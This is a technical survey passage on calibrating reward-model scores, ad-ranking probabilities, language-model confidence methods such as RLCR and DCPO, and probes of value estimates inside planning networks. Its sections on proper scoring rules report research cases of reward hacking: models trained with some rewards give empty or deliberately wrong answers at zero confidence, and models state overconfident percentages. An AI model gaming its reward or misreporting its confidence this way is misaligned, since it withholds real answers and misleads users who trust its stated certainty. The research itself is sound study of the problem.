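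Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the split for a controlled experiment. They trained otherwise identical reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways: with both parts of the loss, with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and with the second part left out. Each model then selected 30 percent of the answers to 1,123 new prompts. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those trained with the correct averages selected answers rated 0.11 higher on average than those trained with shuffled averages, and 0.12 higher than those trained without averages. They did better with all five random seeds. The models trained without averages were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, ordering 76.1 percent of pairs correctly against 75.3, so choosing a model by this benchmark accuracy would have meant picking the worse one for filtering.

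It is still unclear how much this matters for a chatbot. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a model on data filtered with and without the reference subtraction and found no difference in the result.

Ratings also help with comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on ratings guarantees a small error on preferences. This follows from the slope of σ, which never exceeds 1/4. If two scores have errors e₁ and e₂, the predicted preference is wrong by at most |e₁ − e₂|/4, which on average is no more than half the root mean squared error. A root mean squared error of 0.4 therefore gives preferences that are off by at most 20 percentage points on average. A small error on preferences does not guarantee a small error on ratings, since an error of +5 on both answers leaves the predicted preference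 exactly right.

### Cheaper anchors

Coarse labels may be enough to anchor a reward model's ratings. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) prompts a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability of each digit. Training on comparisons then makes the preferred answer more likely to get the higher rating. Even on a bounded scale, comparisons alone don't determine how high the ratings should be, because 9 and 8 satisfy a comparison just as well as 2 and 1. So training also uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to steer ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

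The researchers used RewardBench to test whether a 32-billion-parameter model's probabilities for the three quality levels matched the true levels. The calibration error was 26.7 percent for the original language model, 10.6 percent after training on comparisons, and 5.2 percent with the labels added. These figures are for absolute quality, so they can't be compared with *RewardUQ*'s figures for preferences. Adding the labels lowered ranking accuracy from 91.3 to 88.9 percent on RewardBench but raised it from 66.1 to 67.3 percent on a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness. An AI supplied most of the labels for general prompts, and people lightly corrected them. The researchers suspect that errors in those labels explain the losses.

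An even simpler label says only whether an answer is acceptable. It amounts to a comparison with an imaginary answer whose score is always zero:

P(acceptable) = σ(r(x, y))

Adding the matching loss, −log σ(r) for acceptable answers and −log σ(−r) for the others, makes a score of zero mean an even chance that the answer is acceptable. The scores of 4, 2, −1 and −3 from the earlier example then mean chances of 98, 88, 27 and 5 percent, and a filter at zero becomes reasonable. The formula assumes that one unit of score changes the log-odds of acceptability as much as the log-odds of preference. If that is false, a designer can multiply r in this loss by a constant fitted to the labels. A harder problem is that annotators may apply different standards to different subjects, and the labels would then reintroduce the offset.

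Subtracting a reference answer's score is another easy way to anchor scores, but the Poolwise results show that it puts prompts on a common scale only if the references are equally good for every prompt. A language model writes worse references for hard prompts than for easy ones. If the candidates for an easy prompt deserve 3.5 and 3, and the reference deserves 3.5, they end up with 0 and −0.5. If the candidates for a hard prompt deserve 2 and 1, and the reference deserves 1, they end up with 1 and 0, so the answer that deserves 2 ranks above both answers to the easy prompt.

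Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. If someone prefers an answer to prompt A over an answer to prompt B, the loss contains c(A) − c(B), and the two terms no longer cancel. Enough of these comparisons would leave only one constant free for the whole dataset. However, the comparisons require people to judge, for example, whether a recipe is a better answer than a proof, and it is unclear whether people do this consistently.

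Fitting a calibration curve after training can still leave the estimates wrong for individual prompts. Suppose that answers with a score of 2 are acceptable 90 percent of the time on one kind of prompt and 10 percent of the time on another, and that both kinds are equally common. A curve fitted to all the data will map a score of 2 to 50 percent, which is perfectly calibrated over the whole pool but off by 40 percentage points for each kind of prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several calibrators that also used the reference scores, and none clearly beat the raw scores on new prompts.

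### Search results and advertisements

Search engines had the same problem before chatbots did. A search ranker scores the pages that match a query, but only the order of the pages matters to the user, so developers can train the ranker on which results people clicked and which they passed over. Adding the same constant to every score for a query doesn't change that order.

Choosing ads requires accurate click probabilities as well as the right order. A search engine that earns money per click should show the ad with the highest bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 for an ad with a 2 percent chance of a click, and another bids $1 for an ad with a 5 percent chance. The first ad has an expected income of 4 cents and the second 5 cents, so the search engine should show the second. On the log-odds scale, the two chances are −3.89 and −2.94. If a ranker's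 scores are both 3 too high, the gap between them is still right, but they convert to chances of 29 and 51 percent. The first ad then appears to be worth 58 cents and the second 51, so the search engine shows the wrong ad.

The obvious solution is to train on two losses at once, one for the order and one for the click probabilities. Thies and colleagues credit Sculley (2010) with the first attempt to get accurate rankings and calibrated scores together, and describe later methods by Yan and co-authors (2022) and Zhang and co-authors (2024) as combining two losses in this way. Whether the two losses cooperate depends on the ranking loss. Suppose users click results independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Among the cases with exactly one click, the odds that it fell on the first result are

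p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₂(1 − p₁)]

so a Bradley-Terry loss on clicked and unclicked pairs makes the gap equal to the difference in log-odds. A loss that trains σ(s) to match the click rate wants the same gap and also fixes the level, so one set of scores can satisfy both.

Many rankers use a loss on the whole list of results instead,

−Σ_i y_i·log(e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j))

where y_i is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. On average, this is lowest when each e^(s_i) is proportional to p_i, so that the gap is log(p₁/p₂). For click rates of 90 and 50 percent, the list loss wants a gap of 0.59, while the probability loss wants 2.20. Training on both produces a compromise that is right for neither. For rare events the conflict nearly disappears. At 5 and 2 percent, the two gaps are 0.92 and 0.95.

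An anchor removes the conflict here too. If the designer adds an imaginary result with a fixed score of zero and a constant label of 1 to every query, the list loss is lowest when e^(s_i) = p_i. A score of −3.91 then means a 2 percent chance of a click for any query, and the search engine can multiply that chance by a bid.

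## Confidence scores of language models

There are at least three ways to put a number on a language model's confidence in an answer, and the results can differ widely because training affects each number differently. One way is to ask the model how sure it is. A reply of "90 percent" seems to be a probability already, whereas a search ranker's scores need an anchor before anyone can read them as probabilities.

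### Three numbers for one answer

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened and a model answers "1932". The model writes its answer token by token, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. If "19" has a probability of 0.9 and "32" then has a probability of 0.8, the answer's probability is 0.72.

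The user can also ask for a percentage. The model generates this stated confidence as text, so it might write "90 percent" on six tries out of ten and "80 percent" on the others. Finally, someone can show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability the model assigns to the word "true". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues.

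The probability a model gives its answer depends on things unrelated to confidence. It falls if the model divides its probability between "1932" and "It opened in 1932". It rises after a long chain of reasoning, because the answer usually appears in the reasoning already and the model only has to copy it. Damani and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer's tokens on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. This measure was off by 36 percentage points on average, but it still ranked answers fairly well. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one 72 percent of the time, better than any other measure they tried on that test.

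| Number | What a reward for correct answers alone does to it | What trains it to match correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability | Pushes it towards 1 for the likeliest answer | Pretraining, where the text usually gives the right answer |
| Stated confidence | Nothing directly | A reward that scores the stated number |
| True-or-false probability | Nothing directly | Examples of answers labelled true or false |

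"Nothing directly" doesn't mean that the number stays the same. All three come from the same weights, so training one can change the others.

### Why pretraining rewards honest probabilities

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a large body of text, and its loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Under this logarithmic scoring rule, average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a word follows a certain phrase 60 percent of the time, giving it a probability of 0.7 leads to an average loss of 0.696, while giving it 0.6 leads to 0.673. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite a formal proof that such training leads to calibration, as well as measurements that found calibration in pretrained models.

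A pretrained language model assigns probabilities to what the text will say next. If 70 percent of documents date a bridge to the same wrong year, an accurate forecast gives that year a probability of 70 percent. On exam questions, the text that follows is usually the right answer, so a good forecast of the text is also a good forecast of the truth. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often each option was right. Post-training, the later stages of training, made the match considerably worse.

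Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can write many falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong. If the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, a well-calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But the model writes by sampling from its probabilities, so it still gives a date, and the reader can't see how low the probability was.

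Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the share of a calibrated model's statements that are false. They classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and as invalid otherwise. The share of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of this classifier. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The 2026 version concludes that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated as a forecaster of text, since it should avoid such errors. It is therefore reasonable to accept some loss of calibration in the tokens' probabilities in exchange for better answers, as long as another number still indicates how likely the answer is to be right.

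### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, if the model gives answer a with probability π(a), and that answer has a chance c(a) of being right, the expected reward is

Σ_a π(a)·c(a)

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities the model gives to its answers, so moving probability from a worse answer to a better one always increases it. Suppose three answers have chances of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 of being correct. "Chance" here means the frequency across questions that the model can't tell apart, since the answer to any single question is either right or wrong. The best policy gives the first answer every time, so that answer has a probability of 1 even though it is wrong 60% of the time. Its probability would also be 1 if the chances were 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

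Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make the stronger claim that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. This is too strong, because a policy that splits its probability between two correct responses earns just as much reward. But the reward does not favour keeping any probability on a worse response. A KL penalty would, though the probabilities would then also depend on the penalty's weight.

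*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward does not depend on how confident the model is, so nothing discourages a confident error. A model gets the same reward for an answer whether it adds "5 percent" or "99 percent", which makes this choice-only training with respect to stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with such a reward. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. But the effect on calibration is less uniform than this rise suggests, as the table shows. The table's last two rows come from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

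| Source | Model and test | Number | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | stated | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues | Same model, six other tests | stated | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | answer's probability | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | stated | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | stated | 0.34 | 0.32 |
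| Wang and colleagues | Same model, general questions | stated | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Calibration error fell on the kind of question used in training and rose elsewhere. The fall could have come from higher accuracy alone. On HotpotQA, training raised accuracy from 40 to 63 percent. With that gain, a model that always gave 95 percent confidence would have cut its calibration error from 55 to 32 points. Something close to this seems to have happened, because after training the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

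A model can also look well calibrated on a single test by coincidence. Damani and colleagues' model stated confidence of between 85 and 100 percent on almost every question, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90 percent of the time.

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64 percent versus 40 percent. When a question left out something the model needed, such as which person it was about, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

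### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10 percent chance of being right should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Most popular benchmarks grade models this way, and developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, which rewards guessing even if no single training step does.

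Kalai and colleagues compare two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put it second. They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

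They propose stating the grading rule in the question, for instance that an error loses 3 points or, equivalently, that abstaining earns 75 percent credit. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 75 percent, the same cut-off as in the question-answering game. With the rule stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. As in that game, repeating the questions with different penalties would also narrow down the model's confidence. Under ordinary grading, an answer shows only that this confidence is above zero.

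This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says they can do. It doesn't by itself explain why their stated confidence is too high. A model could guess "1932", add "10 percent", and lose no points on any of these benchmarks, which reward neither honest nor inflated confidence numbers.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on the stated confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

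R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At a confidence of 0.9, these come to 0.99 and −0.81. At 0.2, they come to 0.36 and −0.04.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when the model states q = p, so honesty is best for any given answer. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. If two answers have chances of 0.4 and 0.35, the first gives at most 0.16 and the second at most 0.1225. Honesty and accuracy therefore don't conflict at the optimum.

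The reward for correctness is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. This is the problem of the expert who recommends a bad action because its outcome is easy to predict. RLCR solves it the same way as Oesterheld and Conitzer's firm, which sells shares at a range of prices. Stating a confidence of q is like buying shares at every price from 0 up to q, where each share pays 1 if the answer is right. With doubled stakes, the total profit is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which equals the RLCR reward.

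### When a wrong answer pays better

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the squared error. With a logarithmic penalty, a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with a confidence of 0.5, its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. Its reward is higher, at 0, if it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and a confidence of 0.

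The table shows a model's highest expected reward for an honest attempt under each of four reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0 under all four.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | RLCR with the penalty doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

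Damani and colleagues prove that a reward is safe if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. RLCR only just meets this condition, because at a stated confidence of zero a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. Doubling the penalty breaks the condition. A logarithmic penalty breaks it by an unlimited amount, because ln q falls without limit as the stated confidence q approaches zero.

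In an artificial task designed to test this, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with RLCR, the model predicted correctly 34 percent of the time, and its confidence was off by 2 percentage points on average. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty still answered correctly 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for RLCR.

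In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the problem on realistic questions and named it confidence reward hacking. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
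|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty at about a fifth of the weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the penalty removed about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. The theory predicts this, because the model gains from giving up only when its chance of answering correctly is below one half. A developer might miss this failure on hard questions if overall accuracy were still rising. At full strength, the same two faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, but did little damage on BigMath, an easier set.

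The paper therefore supports RLCR's choice of reward and shows that there is little room to change it. It disagrees with Damani and colleagues only about whether the logarithmic penalty causes trouble outside artificial tasks. Damani and colleagues had suggested that this depends on the data and the size of the model, both of which were different in this paper.

Tan and colleagues also connect RLCR to the exam with penalties. They prove that every safe reward is a weighted mixture of such exams, each with a different penalty for errors, plus constants that never favour a wrong answer. Any positive weights should produce honest reports, but in practice rewards with light penalties for overconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models. Training evidently stops before reaching the optimum, and the weights influence where it stops.

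### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including mathematics, science and trivia. The "classifier" in the table is a second copy of the model, trained on labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
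|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model trained with RLCR states confidence that closely matches its accuracy on questions like those in its training, but on other questions it is still off by 0.21, or 21 percentage points, on average. That is less than half the error of correctness-only training, but a user who took "80 percent" to mean an 80 percent chance of being correct would often be badly misled. With training on mathematics instead, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere, while accuracy fell by 0.2 and 1.6 points respectively. Results also vary between models. For Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

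Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis of its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. RLCR also made the confidence scores more coherent. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different tries, and only one can be right, its confidence scores for them should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA and exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, but by less than with correctness-only training.

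*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the method to several answers at once. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might list tuberculosis at 40 percent, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30 percent each. It thus states in words the distribution over answers that a correctness reward tends to remove from its probabilities. On a test of medical diagnosis, its sets of three answers contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three answers drawn separately from an ordinary RLCR model. However, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55 to 43 percent.

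### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that training one model for both accuracy and calibration puts the two goals in conflict. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident on a question and that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises the average confidence, which was already too high, so a training step that improves accuracy worsens calibration.

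A small example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 in the half of its responses that are right and 0.85 in the half that are wrong. Its average confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.5, a gap of 0.4. If training makes every response right, the average confidence rises to 0.95, as in the proof, but accuracy rises to 1 and the gap shrinks to 0.05. The calibration gradient in the proof omits this effect because it holds accuracy fixed. RLCR also compares the confidence stated for each response with whether that response is right. Its penalty is 0.0025 for the right responses and 0.72 for the wrong ones, so both parts of the reward favour the right ones in this example.

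However, RLCR may teach the model less from its rare successes on hard questions. At a stated confidence of q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, whereas in correctness-only training the difference is always 1. If the model accurately states a confidence of 0.1 on a hard question, the extra reward for finding the right answer is only 0.2.

Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, avoids this by rewarding parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward, and the tokens that state the confidence receive only a calibration reward. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If two of eight answers are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones.

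The calibration reward is minus the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and this target. Tan and colleagues note that this is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones in this example, it does best by stating 0.125, the most common target, although its chance of being right is 0.25. With squared distance, it would do best by stating 0.25.

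In the paper's tests with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8 percent and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5 percent and 0.139 for RLCR. The correctness-trained model scored 60.4 percent, but only 57.4 percent when it also had to state its confidence, so a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost with RLCR is about one point. This average combines different results for easy and hard problems.

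| Test | Correctness only, stating confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

RLCR did better on the three easier tests and worse on the two hardest, as one would expect if it weakens the incentive on hard problems. This evidence is weak, because each AIME has only 30 problems, so seven points is about two problems. But programming tests showed a similar pattern. RLCR lost 5 points on a test where the correctness-trained model solved 32 percent of the problems, and only 1 point on a test where that model solved 94 percent.

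Wang and colleagues later compared the methods on the same model with a different training set-up and did not find the loss. On eight mathematics tests, including three years of AIME, accuracy was 64.2 percent with the correctness reward, 65.3 with RLCR and 64.7 with DCPO. DCPO had the lower calibration error, 0.12 against 0.14, but RLCR more reliably gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Outside mathematics, the two methods had almost the same accuracy and calibration error.

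DCPO's results are compatible with RLCR's theorem, which is about the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ma and colleagues describe what can happen before training reaches that behaviour, when the model starts out overconfident. Whether RLCR reduces accuracy seems to depend on the training set-up, and probably on how hard the problems are. Separating the rewards is a sensible precaution for hard problems, but the later comparison gives little reason to think it is generally necessary.

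### Percentages that a model rarely states

Both methods use reinforcement learning, which can reward only what the model actually does, and a better reward cannot remove this limit. Wang and colleagues found that before this training, three open models stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their responses. A model chooses among percentages through a softmax, so if it writes "30 percent" once in a thousand responses, it will learn very slowly to say so when 30 percent is right.

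As a result, RLCR mostly shifted Qwen3-8B's confidence between a few high values. That is enough to bring average confidence closer to average accuracy, but not to separate hard questions from easy ones. Accuracy was 39 percent lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easy one, while average confidence was only about 10 percent lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that were right. They train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes. With CalibSFT first, RLCR's calibration error fell from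 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

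## Finding and testing value estimates inside a network

Training can have little effect on a percentage that a model almost never writes, but a network may also hold an estimate of its chances that never appears in its output. Researchers look for such estimates in the network's activations, the numbers its internal units compute for each input. These estimates are hardest to interpret in networks that plan internally and learn only from their final choice, because that training doesn't check any of the numbers computed before the choice.

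### Planners that learn from their final move

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a planning procedure into the layers of a network. The procedure repeats two steps:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′) and V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

In a maze, each round spreads the goal's value one square further. The network learns its own version of the rewards r and the transition probabilities P. After a set number of rounds, a final layer uses the Q values at the agent's square to choose a move. The network can be trained just by comparing that move with an expert's.

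Training that only rewards good choices can't determine the scale of the values. If V starts at zero, doubling the learned rewards doubles every Q and V in every round, because max(2x, 2y) = 2·max(x, y). Halving the weights of the final layer then restores the original choices. Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned values for a sample maze, and they rose towards the goal as true values would. However, the researchers judged the network by its moves and did not compare V with the returns the agent earned.

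Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search stores an average value and a visit count for each position. The network in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) instead stores a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and learns how to update the lists and use them to choose a move. No entry has to be a value, so there is no obvious number to compare with a return.

Researchers have studied in much more detail a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has a memory and processes each position several times before it moves. An actor-critic method trained both its choices and a value head on top of the same layers, so its training was not purely choice-only. The network earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it places on a target, and it loses 0.1 for every step.

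*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that this network stores its plan in a form people can read directly. The network's activations form grids with one number per square, and many of the grids stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. Erasing the memory of the 59 grids that hold the plan cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent.

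These activations determine the network's choices much as Q values would. Positive activation spreads back from targets and negative activation from obstacles, and where two directions compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. But the activations do not reflect the penalty for each step, even though a route that finishes a level in 10 steps earns one point more before discounting than a route that takes 20. The network still tends to take the shorter route, because its plan grows by only a few squares in each pass, so the shorter path usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Anyone who inferred from the network's good choices that the activations included the step penalty would be wrong.

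In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to reproduce the value head's output from the network's memory, and it accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variation. This is the nearest thing to a comparison with returns, but it compares one part of the network with another, so it doesn't show how accurate the value head is. The probe probably counts the squares the agent will step on, and that number almost fully determines the value. Probes that read one square at a time did worse, and their outputs showed no sign of separate values for competing plans. The value head thus seems to estimate the value of the current plan, while the activations that select the plan have their own scale.

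### What MuZero's model has to get right

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plans with a model it learns. Given a position and a series of imagined moves, the model produces hidden states, each with a predicted reward, value and next move. Training compares the rewards and values with what happened in play, and the moves with those the search preferred. The values are therefore trained as predictions, but training never compares the hidden states behind them with the actual board or screen, so those states don't have to match it.

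Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea exact in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions v, if in every state

E_model[r + γv(s′)] = E_real[r + γv(s′)]

Suppose a move is equally likely to lead to a position worth 0.9 or one worth 0.5. A model in which the move always leads to a position worth 0.7 passes this test, even if no such position exists. If the goal changes so that the two real positions are worth 0.2 and 0.4, their average is 0.3, but the model's imaginary position may not be worth 0.3. Each additional value function the model must match rules out more of these substitutes. The world-model theorems rely on similar logic, in that a wide range of goals forces an agent to learn the real probabilities.

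*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's models were poor at evaluating policies unlike those that produced the training data. A value of 0.7 from such a system may be a well-calibrated forecast for its usual play even if the hidden states used to compute it match no position that will occur.

### What a probe adds

Many networks have no value head, and a researcher who wants a number has to fit a probe. A simple probe multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability with the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry model:

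p = σ(w·h + b)

The researcher records the activations in many situations, notes whether the agent went on to succeed in each one, and chooses the w and b that make those outcomes most probable.

A probe's calibration can mislead because w and b come from the researcher's data. Suppose a game-playing network has an internal score u, which is −4 in positions that it wins 20 percent of the time and 6 in positions that it wins 80 percent of the time. A probe on u learns the formula σ(0.277u − 0.277), which gives 20 and 80 percent. If we replace u with 10u + 50 everywhere and adjust the later layers so that every choice stays the same, the scores become 10 and 110. A newly fitted probe learns σ(0.0277u − 1.664), which again gives 20 and 80 percent. Both probes are perfectly calibrated, even though the scores are on different scales. A calibrated probe therefore shows that the information is present,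 but not that the agent has a calibrated number. The agent may not even have a single number, because a probe can add up activations that the network never combines.

The choice of labels matters just as much, because it determines which information in the activations a probe learns to use. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of probes on language models' activations on competition mathematics problems, recorded before the model had written anything. One set predicted how hard each problem was for school students, and the other predicted how often the model itself would succeed. The activations contained information about both, but the probes predicted student difficulty more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, against 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

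With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation with the model's own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as Lugoloobi and colleagues let it reason for longer, although it solved more problems. This may be because more of the outcome then depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. The drop could also be noise, because they measured each success rate from only five attempts, and many of those rates are tied once a model solves most problems.

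### Accurate values without full beliefs

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a fitted readout can recover from an untrained network. The paper models an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, a tenth of the trials brought no drink, so a mouse that was still waiting could not be sure whether one was coming. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each of 25 hidden states, which record how long the animal has been waiting and for what. The value of the moment is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so they can't be worked out from the value alone.

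Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks by temporal-difference learning to predict the coming reward, without giving them the probabilities. They then used a linear readout to look for the ideal observer's beliefs in the networks. With 50 units, the readout accounted for 61 percent of the variation in those beliefs when every trial brought a drink, and 67 percent when only some did. But the same method reached 38 and 41 percent on untrained networks with random weights. A large random network responds to its inputs in so many ways that a fitted readout can recover a good deal of information about the beliefs from those responses.

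Networks with only two units learned to estimate value about as well as a model that used the ideal beliefs, but the readout recovered much less of the beliefs from them. Only networks with enough units became fully belief-like. An accurate value estimate therefore does not prove that a network has computed the probabilities of the situations it might be in.

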